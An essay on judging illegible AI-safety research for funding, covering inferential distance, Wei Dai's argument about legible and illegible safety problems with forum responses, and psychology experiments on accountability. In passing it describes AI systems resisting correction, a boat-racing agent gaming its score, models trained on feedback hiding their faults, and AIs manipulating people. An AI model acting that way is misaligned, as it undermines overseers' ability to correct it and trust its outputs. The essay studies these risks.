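| Let someone else explain | A case for the whole set of grants, or an account of one researcher's thinking | Funders or distillers | When a fund sets its budget, or once there is work to explain | Unwritten reasons from the other two, if the distiller is honest; the case for the grants separates nobody |
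| Ask for something concrete | A definition, prediction or experiment | The researcher | Once there is a rough idea to make precise | Often unwritten reasons from neither; good judgment only if the researcher can also design a test |

A newcomer with excellent judgment but no track record, no reasons and no experiment would fail every test in the table. Only a funder willing to back a whole group of such applicants would support this person, and that funder would also support many who have nothing to offer.

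## Illegible to whom? Inferential distance and problems that decision-makers do not see

When a reviewer can't follow an applicant, the applicant may have no argument, or the reviewer may lack the background to understand a good one. Oskar wasn't impressed when the applicant with the question about shifting concepts tried an analogy and dropped it, but a specialist in agent foundations might have seen at once what the analogy was for. A better explanation or a better-prepared reviewer can close a gap in background, but can't make up for a missing argument.

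### Inferential distance

The rationalist community's usual account of such gaps comes from Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). It describes bands of at most 200 hunter-gatherers with no writing, where everyone has the same background knowledge. Someone who finds an oasis has to tell the others where it is, but never has to explain what an oasis is or why they should drink the water. In such a band, a person who says something with no obvious support is probably a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky thinks people still react this way, although a claim in modern science may rest on ideas a hundred steps away from anything the listener already accepts.

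In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this convincing, because physicists learn how often simple theories have succeeded. Someone without that training finds the remark only mildly interesting and thinks the biologist is infatuated with a pet idea, while the biologist decides that non-scientists are hopeless. Yudkowsky says that when an explanation fails, the speaker has usually gone back only one step, but the listener needed two or more.

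He also warns speakers not to hint that they are a dozen steps ahead, since they will sound condescending. This is awkward for the applicant, because "You don't have the background to see why this matters" may be true but is also what someone without an argument would say.

The story about hunter-gatherers is a guess, and Yudkowsky cites no evidence for it. Psychologists have tested the more useful part of his claim, that speakers overestimate how well other people understand them. This is one form of the illusion of transparency, the tendency to think others can see what is in your mind.

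### Speakers and listeners who think they have succeeded

In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while someone else tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time. According to Defense Industry Daily, listeners named 3 songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads as they tapped, but the listeners had only the knocking to go on. An applicant who has thought about one question for two years may similarly overestimate how much a reviewer will understand from a single analogy.

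Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, found that people make this mistake with chatbots too. Their 327 participants, nearly all native German speakers, watched several scenes. In one, a student asks a chatbot whether the cafeteria is open. It says yes, but she finds the doors locked and tells it, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The voice was neutral and the chatbot had no way of knowing about the doors, but participants still tended to expect it to notice the sarcasm and even to reply accordingly.

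Tapping is an extreme case, because a rhythm leaves out most of the song. People do better with speech, but they still overestimate how well they communicate. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* reports an experiment in which Chinese speakers tried to convey one of four possible meanings of an ambiguous phrase. The speakers thought listeners had understood 70% of the time, but the true figure was about 44%, against 25% for random guessing. The listeners thought they had understood 85% of the time. American listeners who knew no Chinese also overestimated how much they had understood.

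The listeners' mistake matters more for grants, because a reviewer may reject an idea they wrongly believe they have understood. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found that Italians overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect, because the familiar sounds made them more confident. A machine learning engineer may similarly misread a proposal in agent foundations more confidently than a biologist would, since the engineer uses words like "agent" and "goal" every day. None of these experiments involved people judging research, so this is only an analogy.

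A colleague who already knows the applicant's idea might judge better than the applicant whether the explanation works. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly found that speakers systematically overestimated how often listeners would understand them, but overhearers who had been told the intended meaning beforehand did not.

Other experiments give less reason to trust an informed colleague. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, asked people to predict how long someone else would take to solve a puzzle. Solvers took 422 seconds on average, counting those who gave up at the ten-minute limit. People who hadn't seen the answer predicted 281 seconds, and people who had seen it were further off, at 216. Yet 33 of 53 other participants chose to tie their own pay to a predictor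 who knew the answer rather than one who didn't. In a later experiment, the error shrank once people could compare their predictions with what had happened.

Applicants can get the same kind of feedback by asking a listener to explain the idea back to them. If the listener leaves something out, the applicant has found a missing step. A reviewer who doubts that there is an idea can also ask a specialist to talk to the applicant and write down what they heard. If the specialist writes a clear argument and the applicant agrees that it is the right one, the problem was inferential distance. If two specialists write down different arguments, the applicant probably doesn't have one yet. This test identifies people who have reasons they haven't written down, but someone with good judgment and no reasons would fail it.

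### Ten steps at 90%

Even a listener who understands every step of an argument may not reach the conclusion. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and a listener accepts each one with probability 0.9 if they accepted those before it. The chance that they accept all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they already accept the first five steps, the chance rises to 59%. If better explanations instead raise the probability for each step to 0.98, the chance that they accept all ten is 82%.

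The calculation assumes that a listener's reaction to each step is independent of their reactions to the others. In practice, people who doubt one step tend to doubt others too. Suppose 10% of listeners distrust the speaker and reject every step, while the other 90% accept every step. Each step still has 90% acceptance, but now 90% of listeners accept the conclusion. At the other extreme, a different 10% might reject each of the ten steps, and then nobody would accept the whole argument. So if all you know is that 90% of an audience accepts each step, the share who accept all ten could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

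A speaker facing the distrustful 10% should establish their credibility without changing the argument, but one who has lost a different group at every step needs a shorter argument. Reviewers can help by naming the step where they stopped, which most rejection letters don't do.

A second argument for a conclusion can also persuade people who reject the first. If two separate ten-step arguments for the same conclusion each persuade 35% of listeners, about 58% will accept at least one, provided that doubts about one are unrelated to doubts about the other.

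The arithmetic also applies to the speaker. If each of ten steps is 90% likely to be true and the steps are independent, the argument has about a 35% chance of being sound. A reviewer who is 35% convinced has then judged it correctly, and an applicant who is sure of it is overconfident. Inferential distance explains why a listener might not see that a step is sound, but the step could still be wrong.

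### An argument that stopped sounding absurd

The main argument for worrying about AI was once far from what most listeners already believed. The argument is roughly that machines may come to outperform people at most intellectual work, that training may give them aims their makers didn't intend, and that a machine with such an aim would have reason to resist correction. A science writer who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 introduced a later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by marvelling at smart people who believe preposterous things. His examples were Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. In 2015, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and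 Anthropic had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) closed part of the gap by setting out the steps of the argument in order, so a reader could object to one of them without having to dismiss the whole subject. Demonstrations let people see some of the steps for themselves. In 2016, OpenAI showed that a system could pursue something its designers hadn't meant. It trained an AI on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets and catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

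Capable AI systems probably did the most to help people understand the argument. Many people had rejected its first step because they couldn't imagine a machine holding a sensible conversation in their lifetimes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they could have such a conversation with a machine themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these changes contributed, and many people who now understand the argument still reject it.

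Supporters of illegible research can fairly point out that early critics dismissed the argument as nonsense because it was many steps removed from what they already believed. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom could always explain it to a patient reader, though few people would take the time to follow a long argument. Their success is encouraging for a researcher who has reasons but hasn't written them down. It is weak evidence about hunches that nobody can explain, and a funder can't infer from it how many other ideas sounded equally absurd in 2008 and still do.

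### How solving one problem can leave less time for another

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai considers how the visibility of a safety problem to decision-makers affects the value of working on it. Dai assumes that company leaders and governments probably won't release an AI while they can see a serious safety problem that nobody has solved. Solving such a problem therefore brings the release forward, which leaves researchers less time for problems that decision-makers can't see and won't delay a release for. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe.

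Suppose there is one hidden problem, and researchers have a 5% chance of solving it in any given year. Over ten years, their chance of solving it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If someone solves the last visible problem and companies therefore release the AI after five years instead of ten, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers would have to double their yearly chance to 10% to get back to about 40%.

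Suppose instead that someone makes the hidden problem visible. Leaders who wait for visible problems to be solved will wait for this one too, so researchers will solve it before the release, however long they take. This is why Dai thinks that making a hidden problem highly visible is almost as good as solving it, and more urgent than working directly on hidden or visible problems. But a problem with a 5% chance of being solved each year takes 20 years on average, so leaders would have to be very patient unless the attention brought in many more researchers.

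Dai's argument began as a hunch. He had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but when he heard that one of them, Joe Carlsmith, was joining Anthropic to do so, he felt bad and couldn't explain why. The explanation came to him one morning as he woke up. He believes the same considerations guided his choice of problems before he could state them. This is a strong example for people who defend hunches, although Kulveit might wonder whether Dai had found the real cause of the feeling or just a good argument that fit it. Either way, other people couldn't look for mistakes in the argument until he wrote it down.

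Dai was amazed that he could find no earlier statement of such a simple idea. One reader replied that the main idea was already in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, and that their reaction to the post was basically "duh".

### If leaders don't wait

Many commenters rejected the assumption that leaders wait, which one called "the halt assumption". That commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected companies to release an AI even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic problems, because their competitors would.

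If leaders will release the AI in five years whatever happens, Dai's argument loses its force. The hidden problem has a 23% chance of being solved in time whether or not anyone solves the visible one, so solving the visible one can only help. Making the hidden problem visible may still help by attracting researchers. If it doubles their yearly chance of success, for example, their chance over five years rises from 23% to 41%, but solving the problem would help much more.

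Suppose that releasing the AI with either problem unsolved would be a disaster. If researchers solve the visible problem now, leaders will release the AI in five years, with a 23% chance that it goes well. If researchers leave the visible problem alone, leaders who wait will release the AI in ten years, after someone has solved that problem, and the chance is 40%. Leaders who don't wait will release it in five years with the visible problem unsolved, which is certain to be a disaster. Leaving the visible problem alone is therefore better only if the chance that leaders wait is more than 0.226 ÷ 0.401, or about 56%. A brief halt wouldn't be enough, because at these rates an extra month raises the chance of solving the hidden problem by only about a third of a percentage point.

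Dai suggested that people who think visible problems rarely delay a release replace "legible problems" in his argument with "problems that are actually likely to delay deployment". His examples were an AI that helps people build bioweapons or says it wants to exterminate humanity, and, for xAI, one that is too "woke". The argument remains valid with this change, but it covers far fewer problems. One commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay an AI because of a mediocre model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, so if Carlsmith improved the spec, the AI would arrive just as soon and be somewhat safer.

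It is hard to tell from current releases whether companies would hold back a dangerous model that had visible problems. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), capabilities were still growing exponentially in early 2026, alignment was improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and known weaknesses remained, such as models' vulnerability to deliberate attacks. Companies do, then, release models with visible problems, but a commenter on Dai's post observed that those models weren't very dangerous yet. A company that ships a chatbot people can trick into rudeness might still hold back one that could help start a pandemic.

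Wentworth agreed with much of Dai's conclusion, but he worried that people often solve visible problems in ways that make the hidden ones worse. His main example was training models on human feedback. If people reward answers that look good to them, a model may learn to hide its faults. This objection doesn't depend on whether leaders wait. Wentworth was also suspicious of Dai's own reasoning because it implies that people shouldn't do something good in case others respond badly. Dai replied that research on making AI more capable also does its harm partly through other people's decisions, such as releasing a system too early. He added that people who favour such research defend it in the same way, as a good thing whose side effects they can leave to others.

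Christiano has long defended work on current models as preparation for harder problems, and Dai put this counterargument in a footnote. If you have to solve a visible problem before you can solve a hidden one, skipping the visible one gains nothing. In the toy model, solving the visible problem might shorten the time available from ten years to five but raise the yearly chance from 5% to 15%, which would increase the overall chance from 40% to 56%. Dai doubts that the dependence is this strong, and asks whether researchers who accept it have looked for problems even less visible than the ones they are preparing for.

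### Whether hidden problems are worth finding

The commenter who named the halt assumption also worried that a problem's visibility might track its importance fairly well. If so, Dai's post would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems and into "fruitless navel-gazing". The commenter didn't claim to know this, but asked Dai for an example of a problem that had once seemed obscure and was now obviously important, other than the need for alignment itself, which they had accepted for as long as they could remember.

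A comment under Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), proposed as a rule that the longer a problem goes without a clear explanation of how it leads to catastrophe, the more likely it is to be "terminally illegible", meaning that it would never cause a catastrophe.

The harder people have looked for a clear story of why a problem is dangerous, the more their failure to find one suggests that it is harmless. Suppose you initially give a problem a 50% chance of being dangerous, and think that if it is, serious effort would have a 20% chance each year of producing a clear story. After ten years without one, the probability that the problem is dangerous falls to about 10%. But if only one or two people have worked on it, with a 5% chance of success each year, the probability falls only to about 37%. The same commenter suggested recording how many hours people had spent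 looking, which would help a reader choose between these figures. TsviBT told newcomers that the most important problems tend to be illegible, but without such records nobody can tell whether that is true or whether most illegible problems are rightly neglected.

Researchers might also be able to leave hidden problems until later. The commenter argued that if developers build an AI that lets people correct it, they can work out most of the philosophical questions afterwards, perhaps with its help. Dai replied by pointing to his worry that human morality is often a product of competition for status, which can exaggerate fairly random values to a frightening degree. People with the power to correct an AI could use that power to replace good values with bad ones.

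Others thought the best time to study a problem is when it becomes visible, because researchers can then reproduce it in real models and test solutions. The argument is strong if the problem appears well before it does serious harm, but it fails if the problem first appears in a system too powerful to correct.

### Hidden from one audience and obvious to another

One commenter called legibility a "two-place word", because a problem is visible or hidden only to a particular audience, just as an idea is distant only from a particular listener. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, may understand the danger of losing control of an AI far better than the average voter does. The commenter thought that if voters understood it as well as he does, they probably wouldn't let anyone try to build such a system. On this view, the urgent task is to tell the public what specialists already know, as MIRI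 has been trying to do.

Dai agreed that some people were already following his logic without stating it, but thought MIRI was applying it poorly because it concentrates on one danger, an AI with the wrong aims taking over. If someone found a convincing way to give AIs the right aims, the public would see no reason to hold back, even though the other hidden problems would remain.

The reader who had mentioned Shlegeris's talk used the same point to explain why researchers who accept Dai's reasoning still work on different things. They all try to work on problems that leaders can't yet see, but they disagree about which problems those are. Those who study today's models may think that company executives don't see their problems either, but will as AIs improve, and they want to have solutions ready by then. Dai works on philosophical problems that he doesn't expect executives to notice in time.

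Another commenter listed four reasons why a problem might be hard to see. It may affect only future systems, it may take many steps of inference to explain, people may be thinking about current systems in the wrong way, or it may be politically or emotionally inconvenient. Good writing helps most with inferential distance and wrong assumptions. For problems that affect only future systems, a demonstration can help if researchers manage to build a small version of the failure. But when a problem is inconvenient, leaders may understand it and still prefer not to act.

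The applicant's question could be hard to see for the first two reasons, since it is mainly about future AIs and explaining why it matters takes several steps. The experiment with red blocks might make both easier to grasp, but it would only show that the question makes sense, and a reviewer could still doubt that it matters.

### Trying to make hidden problems visible

Readers kept asking Dai for examples. He had left them out on purpose, because readers who can't see a problem tend to dismiss it as unreal when someone names it, and might then dismiss the general argument too. A few days later, he gave in and published a list of the problems he had tried to explain over the years.

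One problem Dai raises is that power over space colonies or huge virtual worlds might corrupt the people who hold it, or reveal that their values were bad all along. Another is that AIs might manipulate people without anyone intending it. Dai also worries that safety precautions could put a careful developer at a disadvantage in a race. He said that some of the problems he had raised had become easier for people to see, perhaps partly through his efforts, while others remained obscure to many important groups.

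When someone asked whether people outside MIRI's circle had made progress on these problems, Dai couldn't think of much. He preferred to judge his work by how many leaders, officials and voters now understood that the problems existed, and thought his main weakness was that he reached few people beyond LessWrong. Seeing the whole list in one place, he found it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about explaining it all. Future AI advisers might help, but only if they are good at philosophy, and Dai considers the lack of such AIs another hidden problem.

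One reader had given up on persuading leaders. They argued that companies won't understand what it isn't profitable for them to understand, and that a leader who slowed down would face pressure from investors or lose to a competitor. They wanted people to pressure the companies from outside and spread power over AI more widely. Another replied that the heads of AI companies would gladly accept a way to keep AI under control, since they would die too if control were lost. Dai accepted that markets were a problem, but doubted that spreading power would help, because a larger number of developers would still compete with each other. He preferred international agreements and government bans.

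Dai ended the list with an approach that might need less explanation. Leaders could learn that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see, and so stop treating the known problems as a complete list. The commenter who had asked for examples still thought the best way to convince anyone of this was to find a problem that was obscure at first but was later shown to have a clear path to catastrophe. They had skimmed Dai's list and couldn't think of such a problem.

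LessWrong users were still citing Dai's original post in May 2026, including in a discussion of how to train new safety researchers. Dai's argument makes funding decisions harder. If important problems can be invisible to intelligent people, a reviewer who sees no point in an applicant's question should be less confident that it has none. But every applicant with an obscure question can make this argument. One of Dai's commenters, who had given up a good deal of income to work on such problems, asked how to distinguish people who were making something worthwhile understandable from those who were wasting their time, and had no answer.

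## Does having to justify a judgment improve it?

A funder who asks for an applicant's reasons can read them, and may also hope that having to write them makes the applicant think better. Psychologists have tested this idea since at least the early 1980s, using the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify your beliefs or actions to others.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when having to justify a judgment reduces bias, has no effect, or makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also want accuracy, care more about how people reached their judgment than how it turned out, know the subject reasonably well, and have a legitimate reason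 to ask. Otherwise, people are more likely to adopt the audience's view or defend the view they already hold.

Philip Tetlock, who did much of the original research on accountability, told Beck (2017) in an interview that it almost always influences decisions but helps only in quite specialised forms. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) described accountability as "more mantra than panacea" in US intelligence agencies, which redesigned their accountability systems after the attacks of September 2001.

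### Knowing who will be listening

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them in a recorded conversation with another participant. The experimenters described this participant as liberal or conservative, or said nothing about the participant's politics. Some people wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and others rated the policies first.

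Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue got a 1, someone who recognised two sides got a 3, and people who connected the two scored higher. The participants' ratings of the policies also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Liberal views, thoughts first | Liberal views, ratings first |
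|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People's thinking was most complex when they hadn't yet committed to a view and didn't know what the listener believed. Tetlock and his co-authors call this preemptive self-criticism, because people look for objections before anyone has raised them. When people knew the listener's views, they shifted their own towards them instead. Those who had already rated the policies didn't shift much, but they wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts if they expected to defend their ratings. Commitment alone didn't have this effect, since anonymous participants' thoughts were about equally complex whether they wrote them before or after rating the policies.

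Tetlock and colleagues found that the shift towards the listener's view shrank, but didn't vanish, when they took account of the thoughts people had written privately. Some participants had probably talked themselves into that view while imagining the conversation, and others may only have been polite. Tetlock described to Beck "elastic-band shifts", in which people move to where the audience is and snap back once it has gone.

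More complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate. The questions in this experiment had no agreed answers, and even the best group scored 2.05, well short of clearly recognising two sides.

An earlier experiment by Tetlock used a murder trial, in which people tend to give too much weight to the evidence they read first. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his early work, having to justify a verdict helped only if people knew about the requirement before they saw the evidence. People who found out afterwards had presumably already read the later evidence in the light of their first impression.

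There is also some evidence that the listener's knowledge matters. People who read an essay tend to assume the writer believes it, even when someone else assigned the position. Tetlock and colleagues report that people made this mistake less often when they expected to justify their impression to someone who might know as much as they did, and more often when they expected only to pass it on to someone who knew nothing about the writer. But the tasks also differed, since passing on an impression is easier than defending it.

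Legitimacy matters because people who think a listener has no right to ask may say whatever will end the questions. Even a legitimate audience can make people defensive if they have a lot to lose. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision-makers committed the most additional resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

### Taking too much into account

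Self-critical people look at more evidence, which is a mistake if most of it is irrelevant. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that his friends considered him honest, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these extra facts useless for predicting grades.

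The average grade was 3.0. Among students who expected no questions about their predictions, the predictions were 0.58 away from this average when the students knew only Robert's study hours, and 0.32 away when they also had the irrelevant facts. Among students who expected an interview about their reasoning, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11. The irrelevant facts reduced that distance by about 45% in the first group and 82% in the second. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, while another thought his tennis showed energy, which would help them.

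When the extra facts were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, the students facing an interview made more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 against 0.67), so they weren't just being cautious. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability made people use more information but didn't make them better at telling which information was useful. They found the same pattern when the students estimated the chance that a therapy patient was a child abuser.

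Expecting to explain themselves made the students work harder to find meaning in irrelevant details. They may have reasoned that people don't normally mention tennis for no reason, but the experimenters had told them that they might not find the information useful, and both groups had received the same facts.

### Judging the reasons or the results

Lerner and Tetlock advise judging people on how they reached a conclusion, which psychologists call process accountability. Under outcome accountability, people answer only for whether they turned out to be right. Many researchers have preferred process accountability because pressure to get results gives people no guidance, and Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared such pressure to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

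Siegel-Jacobs and Yates tested both kinds in 1996, in two experiments where people judged other people's attitudes. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability didn't make the judgments more accurate overall. In one experiment it improved calibration, meaning that claims people held with 70% confidence were true closer to 70% of the time. In the other it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. People who had to explain their process also used irrelevant information more often, much like the students who read about Robert's tennis.

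In the largest experiment, scoring forecasters on outcomes worked better than scoring them on process. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to groups in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The volunteers gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All had the same training, but the organisers scored some only on accuracy, some only on how they went about forecasting, and some equally on both. Half of the process score was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half was based on how useful forecasters outside the experiment found the volunteers' written reasons.

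The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and calculated a Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for completely wrong ones. The outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. On yes-or-no questions, the gap between the outcome and process groups is roughly the difference between always giving the right answer a 63% chance and always giving it 59%. The groups differed less when forecasters were scored individually, and individuals in the mixed group did about as well as those in the outcome group. The process group fell further behind as the season went on.

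This is partly what you would expect, since the organisers had told the process group that accuracy wouldn't count. But a fund that grades applications only on their reasoning gives applicants the same incentive.

The process group's written reasons led readers to change their forecasts 10.6% of the time, against 8.2% for the outcome group's. When readers changed a forecast, it became more accurate 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons. So explaining yourself may help your readers even if it doesn't help you, which is probably the best argument for the explicit-reasoning norm in the literature on accountability. But a fund can't treat a persuasive explanation as a sign of good judgment, because the most persuasive group was also the least accurate of the three.

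Chang and colleagues also reported that a group with no accountability did much worse than one judged on outcomes, scoring 0.411 against 0.282. But this part of the experiment took place on a separate platform, and they warn that the groups were not well matched. The group with no accountability received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the difference, because an untrained group judged on outcomes scored 0.269. The lack of feedback might, since people who never find out how they are doing have little chance to improve.

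### Good explanations and good judgments

In Hoffmann's own experiments, everyone got feedback, but only some people had to explain their judgments. In the first, 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The formula was so complicated that people did best by remembering similar bugs. Over 250 training rounds, one group had to explain 20 of its estimates well enough for someone else to reproduce them. In a final test on new bugs, that group was off by 6.2 points on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.5 for those who hadn't explained any. In the second experiment, 110 people judged bugs whose features simply added up, so explaining ought to have helped. The errors were 6.2 and 5.8. In both experiments, the statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that explaining had no effect.

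Hoffmann and colleagues also rated how much information each explanation contained. People who gave more informative explanations weren't noticeably better at the task. The correlation was close to zero in the first experiment (−0.03) and weak in the second (0.16, which with 55 people could easily be chance).

The first experiment bears on Kulveit's claim that a Go grandmaster would play worse if he had to choose moves he could justify. Other laboratory studies have found that giving reasons can worsen intuitive choices, but in this experiment it did no clear harm to judgments people made from memory. However, Hoffmann's participants didn't know which estimates they would have to explain until they had made them, and they earned money for accuracy. They therefore had no reason to choose estimates because they were easy to defend, whereas grant applicants often have a reason to choose projects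 that way.

### What has held up

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance between people held accountable for their process and people held accountable for their outcomes. When they split the experiments by task difficulty, outcome accountability led to better performance on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability led to better performance on simple tasks, by almost a full standard deviation.

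The split between simple and complex tasks is a reasonable hypothesis but not much more, so it is a weak basis for judging alignment researchers on outcomes, even though their work is certainly complex. Only three experiments fell into the simple group, and results varied enormously within both groups. Two doctoral students in nursing rated the tasks for complexity, and they gave the lowest possible score to thinking up ideas for a new product, which is arguably closer to choosing a research problem than any other task on the list. The paper also gives the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for the forecasting tournament and for a 2007 computer simulation, which looks like a copying error.

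Experiments on single tasks also give mixed results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when people had to weigh several cues and add them up. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this advantage disappeared in a task with a more complicated pattern.

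A well-known argument for judging people on how they decide rests on a result that has replicated poorly. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported that people were less likely to keep putting money into a failing investment when held accountable for their decision process, and more likely to when held accountable for the outcome. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues couldn't reproduce this, although they followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could. They then tried again with a stronger form of accountability. The entry *Deescalation strategies* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists their attempt as the only one and records it as failed. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) likewise reports that neither kind of accountability affected people's excessive fear of losses in its first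 two experiments.

There is somewhat better evidence that the timing of accountability matters. Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013), in *The de-escalation of commitment*, found that people were less likely to persist with a failing course of action if they knew before deciding that they would have to answer to an audience with unknown views. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, but neither this study nor the 1989 experiment with liberal and conservative listeners seems to have had a large replication.

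Some effects also appear in professionals. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), regulators who expected to explain themselves took longer to decide, remembered the information better, and didn't give too much weight to whatever they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information their own colleagues would accept, even if other information was more accurate.

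There is decent evidence that people who expect to be questioned about a judgment put more effort into it, and that they lean towards their audience's views when they can tell what those views are. There isn't good evidence that judging people on their reasons generally makes them more accurate than judging them on their results.

### Posting a theory of impact on a forum

None of these experiments involved people choosing research problems. Most used students and tasks that took an hour or so, and even the tournament's questions had clear answers within months. Applying the results to alignment researchers therefore requires inference, and a prediction that seems obvious could still be wrong.

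Suppose a researcher is about to post a theory of impact on LessWrong, and has read enough of Yudkowsky and Christiano to guess what each would say about it. The experiments suggest that she will shift her view towards that of whichever one she expects to read the post, perhaps without noticing. This would be bad for the field, because her post would look like an independent opinion when it was partly based on her guess about his.

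But Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree with each other, so Lena can't please both. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) studied people who had to answer to audiences with conflicting views. Some people in this position stall or pass the decision to someone else, while others work hard to find a complex compromise. Lena might write something too vague to offend anyone or, better, think more carefully about why the two disagree. A forum whose leading members argue in public is probably better for careful thinking than one where they all agree.

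It also matters when Lena starts thinking about her readers. If she has already spent six months on the project, she will probably use the post to defend it, and expecting hostile comments could make her reasons more one-sided than her private notes. If she posts while still choosing between three projects, she has less to defend but would be more easily swayed by her readers, because in the 1989 experiment the people who shifted towards their listener's views were those who hadn't yet committed themselves. Posting early is therefore clearly better only if she can't predict what her readers want to hear.

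Her readers will judge her reasons rather than her results, because they vote and comment within days and results may take years. Judging by the tournament, this should make her post more useful to others without improving her choice of project. Many readers also know the standard arguments well, which should stop her from getting away with a weak version of one. They will be less help if her idea is new, because few will know enough to see what is wrong with it.

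Lena chose to post, so she will probably regard most questions as fair. But if a stranger responds to a half-formed idea by demanding a theory of impact, she may give a worse answer. She might invent a chain of steps to end the exchange, and then feel obliged to defend it.

### Filling in a funder's form

The applicant with the question about shifting concepts doesn't know who will read the application, which ought to encourage self-criticism. But many funders make their preferences known, as Open Philanthropy did when it steered applicants away from conceptual work. An applicant who reads such advice might describe the question as a project about locating concepts inside neural networks. If this is a real change of mind, whether it is an improvement depends on whether the funder is right about which areas matter. If it is an elastic-band shift, which reverses once the grant is awarded, the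 fund will get a different project from the one it paid for.

Funders can't easily hide their preferences, and applicants would waste a lot of time if they did. But funders could keep the benefit of an unknown audience by adding a reader whose opinions the applicant can't look up, such as a specialist from a neighbouring field. The specialist would need to know enough to recognise a bad argument.

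A fund is entitled to ask applicants to justify their projects, since it is paying, but grant application forms usually ask too late. Most applicants have already chosen a project and need the money, so they have a strong incentive to defend it. It would be better to ask for a short note before people choose a project, as long as the fund makes clear that it doesn't expect them to stick to what they wrote.

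The fund could also ask applicants for a few predictions that can be checked before the grant ends. An applicant might give a 70% chance that an existing method will fail to track a concept in a small model after the model is trained on new material. Someone could score both the prediction and the reasons for it a few months later. This would resemble the tournament's mixed group, whose members forecast about as well as the outcome group and persuaded readers nearly as often as the process group. But the tournament had 137 questions and a grant might have five, so a few lucky guesses would count for too much. Applicants might also choose easy questions over important ones.

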